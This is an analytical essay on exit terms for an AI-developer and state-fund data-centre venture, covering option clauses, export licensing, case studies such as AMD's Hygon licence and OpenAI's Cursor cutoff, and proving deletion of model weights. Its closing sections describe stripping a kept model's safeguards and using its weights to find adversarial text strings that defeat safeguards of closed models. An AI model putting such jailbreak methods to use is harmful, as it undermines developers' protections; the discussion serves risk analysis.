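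In Portugal, the chance that the foreign owner would take over a joint venture began to rise after about six years, but the local owner's chance did not. Mata and Portugal think that foreigners learn about a country more easily than locals learn a technology. In the example venture, the fund would probably take over instead, because the site is in the host state and depends on its power supply. But the fund would then own a data centre without having learned to make the model that runs in it.

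### What an exit clause has to settle

The owners need to agree on what allows one of them to leave, who buys, at what price, and what the business may keep using afterwards. Pyle advises putting these terms in one chart before drafting, because contracts tend to scatter them over many clauses.

A call option lets one owner buy the other's share at a price or formula fixed in advance. A put option lets an owner force the other to buy its share. In their American power-equipment venture, the engineering company ABB had a call and Westinghouse had a put. The management scholar Bruce Kogut explains in Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly* that the venture was therefore likely to end with Westinghouse selling its share to ABB.

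For the example venture, a call for the fund and a put for the developer would work better than a buy-sell clause, which could leave the developer as sole owner of a site it cannot move. The options could be tied to specified trigger events.

| Trigger | Who may leave | What follows | The model meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer withholds a model it promised | Fund | Fund buys the site below the appraised price | Present models run for 12 months |
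| Fund or host state breaks the security rules | Developer | Fund must buy the developer's share at the full price | Developer withdraws the keys; the older emergency model stays |
| No agreed budget for two years | Either | Fund buys at the appraised price | Present models run for 12 months |
| A competitor buys the developer or the fund's share | The other owner | It has 90 days to decide | No new models until it does |
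| Home state blocks deliveries for 90 days | Fund | Fund buys the building; chips wait for a licence | Whatever the home state still allows |
| Experts find the model dangerous and the developer cannot repair it in 90 days | Either | Appraised price, no penalty | Only the older model |

The appraiser should come from a third country. The neutral experts who would review a government's suspension should also review any use of the safety trigger. Otherwise, either owner could use a safety complaint to escape a bad deal.

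According to Pyle, fewer than a quarter of agreements bar the owners from selling their shares to outsiders for an initial period, and the median period is five years. About 12% tie exit to performance. For example, the tyre makers Goodyear and Sumitomo agreed that either could leave if their venture failed to win 6% of the Japanese market. A host state could ask for a similar right to leave, which would apply if its engineers still could not adapt and run a public model without help by the third year.

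Notice periods in AI can be very short. Reflection, an American startup that develops open models, is renting chips from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, for $150 million a month through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). That comes to $6.3 billion over 42 months, but either company can leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the firm commitment is closer to $900 million. A state that had built a power station for one tenant would want years of notice, or a payment that covered the station. With a fixed end date, like the one in Microsoft's licence from OpenAI, both sides at least know when to start looking for a replacement.

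### AMD and the design that stayed in China

In 2016 the American chip designer AMD licensed a server processor to two Chengdu companies it owned jointly with a Chinese group now called Hygon. AMD controlled the first, with a 51% stake, and that company held the processor core and arranged production. AMD owned 30% of the second, which designed the finished chips around the core and sold them in China, so customers there could buy from a Chinese company. AMD was to receive $293 million in stages, plus royalties.

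In June 2019 the US Commerce Department put Hygon and both ventures, including the one in which AMD had the majority, on its Entity List. Anyone sending them American technology then needed a licence. AMD stopped supplying technology but kept its shares. The listing restricted new transfers but did not require Hygon to return the design or stop using it.

Hygon kept selling processors derived from AMD's design, developed later generations itself and added a line of AI chips. It listed on the Shanghai stock exchange in 2022. Its revenue grew from 379 million yuan in 2019 to about 9.2 billion ($1.3 billion) in 2024, partly because Chinese customers wanted domestic suppliers.

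AMD's 51% stake gave it no way to take the chip design back. Licensing only one generation did limit the loss, because Hygon had to develop every successor itself. An AI developer could limit its licence in the same way, but its partner would need less work to develop successors.

### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey became a partner in the American-led F-35 fighter programme in 2002. Its companies made about 1,000 of the aircraft's parts, including sections of the fuselage and landing gear, and it planned to buy 100 jets. In July 2019 it received Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, which the Americans feared would help Russia learn to detect the F-35. The United States announced Turkey's removal from the programme five days later.

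When Turkey was expelled from the F-35 programme, the Pentagon expected to spend $500–600 million on moving Turkish companies' work to other suppliers and to finish by March 2020. It then decided to let existing contracts run, and the programme kept buying Turkish parts for new aircraft until 2022, nearly three years after the expulsion was announced.

Turkey claimed back the $1.4 billion it had paid. The first jets built for it never left the United States, and the US Air Force bought eight aircraft meant for Turkey. By the end of 2025, Turkey had received no F-35s and its claim had not been publicly settled, though the two governments had discussed its possible return to the program. The American side could wait because it held the aircraft, the software and most of the money.

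After the expulsion, Turkish companies kept their skill in making precision parts, and some now work on Turkey's own fighter, the KAAN. But Turkey still depends on the country that expelled it. The KAAN first flew in February 2024 with American engines, which Turkey needs the US government's permission to buy.

The programme is a better model for an AI developer than AMD's licence, because Turkey made parts without receiving the full design. A fund that built only the speech recognition and the hospital software could leave in much the same way. The developer would then need other suppliers for those parts, and the contract should give it time to find them.

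### OpenAI and Cursor

Software companies can separate faster, as OpenAI's dispute over Cursor showed. Cursor is an AI coding tool that offers models from several developers. In April 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's company xAI, announced a partnership with Cursor that included an option to buy it for $60 billion, according to the investor Tunguz. In June SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, and it completed the purchase on 14 August.

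OpenAI's contract with Cursor had a change-of-control clause that gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a new owner took over. OpenAI cancelled on 28 August and set the cutoff for 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. The cutoff was exactly 90 days after the purchase, which suggests a 90-day window, though OpenAI has not published the clause.

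OpenAI kept its existing models available to Cursor during the notice period but would supply no new ones. OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, and developers could still use them through their own accounts or another cloud, so Cursor could manage the loss. A ministry that had built its services around a single model would have been in a much weaker position.

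Ending Cursor's access to OpenAI's models could not take back anything SpaceX's companies had already learned. Musk had admitted in court that xAI used answers from OpenAI's models to train its own, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). SpaceX's AI unit and Cursor had also been training a model together for months, according to Fortune (2026), though there is no public evidence that they used OpenAI's answers to train it.

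The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new date. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, would get OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including its most capable model, Astra. In return, the agreement strengthens protections around the use of the models and their answers.

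The companies have not published those protections or, as The Standard (2026) notes, the price. OpenAI mentioned technical progress but did not explain why it had changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats a guess by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the clause let it renegotiate with an owner it had not chosen. The example venture needs such a clause too, because a state could transfer its fund's 49% to another arm of government, such as the defence ministry.

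### The example venture separates

In this scenario, the example venture replaces its chips in the fourth year, and the fund uses its call option at the end of the sixth. An appraiser values the site at $20 billion, more than the $15 billion it cost, because electricity connections have become scarcer. The fund owes the developer 51% of that, or $10.2 billion.

A buyer who pays for the developer's share may still need American approval to own the chips. Under American export rules, a change of end user inside a country can require a licence even if no machine moves. The venture may also have bought its chips under an approval for American companies and their subsidiaries, like the one in the July rule for the UAE, and it stops being a subsidiary once the developer sells. The contract should therefore divide the price.

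| Part of the site | Value | Developer's 51% | When the fund pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, building, cooling and power connection | $9 billion | $4.59 billion | On the day of transfer |
| Chips and servers | $11 billion | $5.61 billion | When the home state licenses the transfer |
| Total | $20 billion | $10.2 billion | |

If the chips lose a fifth of their starting value each year, every month of waiting costs about $183 million, including $94 million for the developer. If the home state refuses the licence, the owners can sell the chips to an approved company, perhaps an American cloud provider, which could leave them in place and rent the hall. The fund would then be only a landlord, despite having tried for six years to become more than that. Before signing, the fund should ask the home state whether it would license such a transfer, though the answer may not bind a later government.

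The licence to the model ends at the same time, but hospitals can't change models immediately. Companies usually handle this with a transition service agreement, under which the departing owner keeps supplying what the business needs for a limited period. Here the developer could run its current models for another 12 months at the old price and help customers switch. The venture keeps its training examples and tests, so its engineers can use those months to adapt a replacement.

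The licence also promised the fund each model's training recipe three years after launch. By the end of the sixth year, the fund has the recipes for models from the first three years, but not for later ones. If the contract doesn't cover the later recipes, the fund will claim that it has paid for them, and the developer will reply that the promise ended with the licence. A refund for each undelivered recipe would be easier to agree on than a handover to a former partner.

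### Ordering a deletion and proving one

The developer can require the fund to delete every copy of the weights. Regulators have ordered companies to delete AI models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had developed from users' photos and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. A false statement could have led to prosecution in an American court, but officials of a host state would have little reason to fear prosecution there.

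Technical checks work on machines that the developer knows about. If the file is encrypted and the developer destroys every copy of the key, the encrypted copies become useless wherever they are. Inspectors can also shred the disks. For a machine that must stay in use, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a test in 2010 in which the inspector fills the machine's entire memory with random data and then asks for it back. If the machine can return all of it, there was no room left for the old contents.

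Filling a server's two terabytes of storage with random data would overwrite a one-terabyte file of model weights, but no test can rule out a copy on a drive kept elsewhere.

It is easier to show that somebody kept a copy than to show that nobody did. The developer can give each site a slightly different version of the weights, so that a leaked file can be traced to its source. The fund could also leave money with a custodian for some years and lose it if a copy turned up. These measures deter sales to criminals or rival companies better than they deter secret use, because a ministry that ran the model on an isolated network would leave nothing for the developer to find.

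Kogut's older advice for joint ventures was to assume that shared technology will leak. The owner should charge for it when the venture starts, or not share it if no price would be enough. The price of model weights depends largely on how long a copy would stay better than the models anyone can download.

### How fast a kept copy loses value

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that models with freely available weights trailed the best models by about three months on average. A year earlier, using different methods, it had estimated a lag of about one year. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models, many of them free to download, had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. These averages are based on benchmarks, and a free model that matches an older leading model on tests may still perform worse in practical settings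 such as hospitals.

A former partner that kept the newest model would thus have had an advantage over everyone else for three months to a year. Suppose the advantage is worth $365 million a year at first and shrinks steadily to nothing. The copy is worth about $46 million if free models catch up in three months, and $183 million if they take twelve. Both amounts are small compared with the $10.2 billion for the site, before counting the chips and electricity needed to run the model.

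On the same figures, if the developer had a 10% chance of discovering a kept copy, the fund's deposit would have to exceed $1.8 billion to make keeping a copy worth $183 million unprofitable on average. A deposit of that size is conceivable in a deal this big, but it would not deter a state that wanted the model for its army or intelligence service.

The holder could also use the copy to catch up, because researchers could distil it into a new model without usage limits or monitoring.

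### Why the danger lasts longer

Better competitors can lower a model's price, but they don't make it less capable of harm. If it can break into a hospital's computers today, it will still be able to do so when five better models are on sale, unless the hospital has repaired the flaw, and many organisations take years to replace old equipment. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, no software update would remove the biological weakness that the weapon exploited.

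A kept copy of a model adds little once anyone can download a model with the same abilities. But developers may remove dangerous knowledge from models they release openly, or not release the most dangerous ones at all. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations. A stolen copy of such a model could still have dangerous abilities that free models lack, long after they had matched it at writing letters and adapting to local languages.

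A former partner that keeps a copy of a model's weights can also remove the model's safeguards and give it better tools and more computing time, so the copy may become more dangerous after the venture ends. The copy may also help people attack the developer's later models. Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that strings of text designed using the weights of open models could also defeat the safeguards of closed ones, including ChatGPT. A former partner could use the older model's weights to search for such strings in private, then try them on its successors.

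The developer can reduce its commercial loss by giving twelve months' notice and, like OpenAI with Cursor, delivering no new models in that period. The newest model at the site will then be at least a year old when the venture closes, and by Epoch's estimates, free models should be close to it by then. The fund should pay less for the ageing service. If a model's abilities would still be dangerous after that year, the developer should never send its weights to the site.
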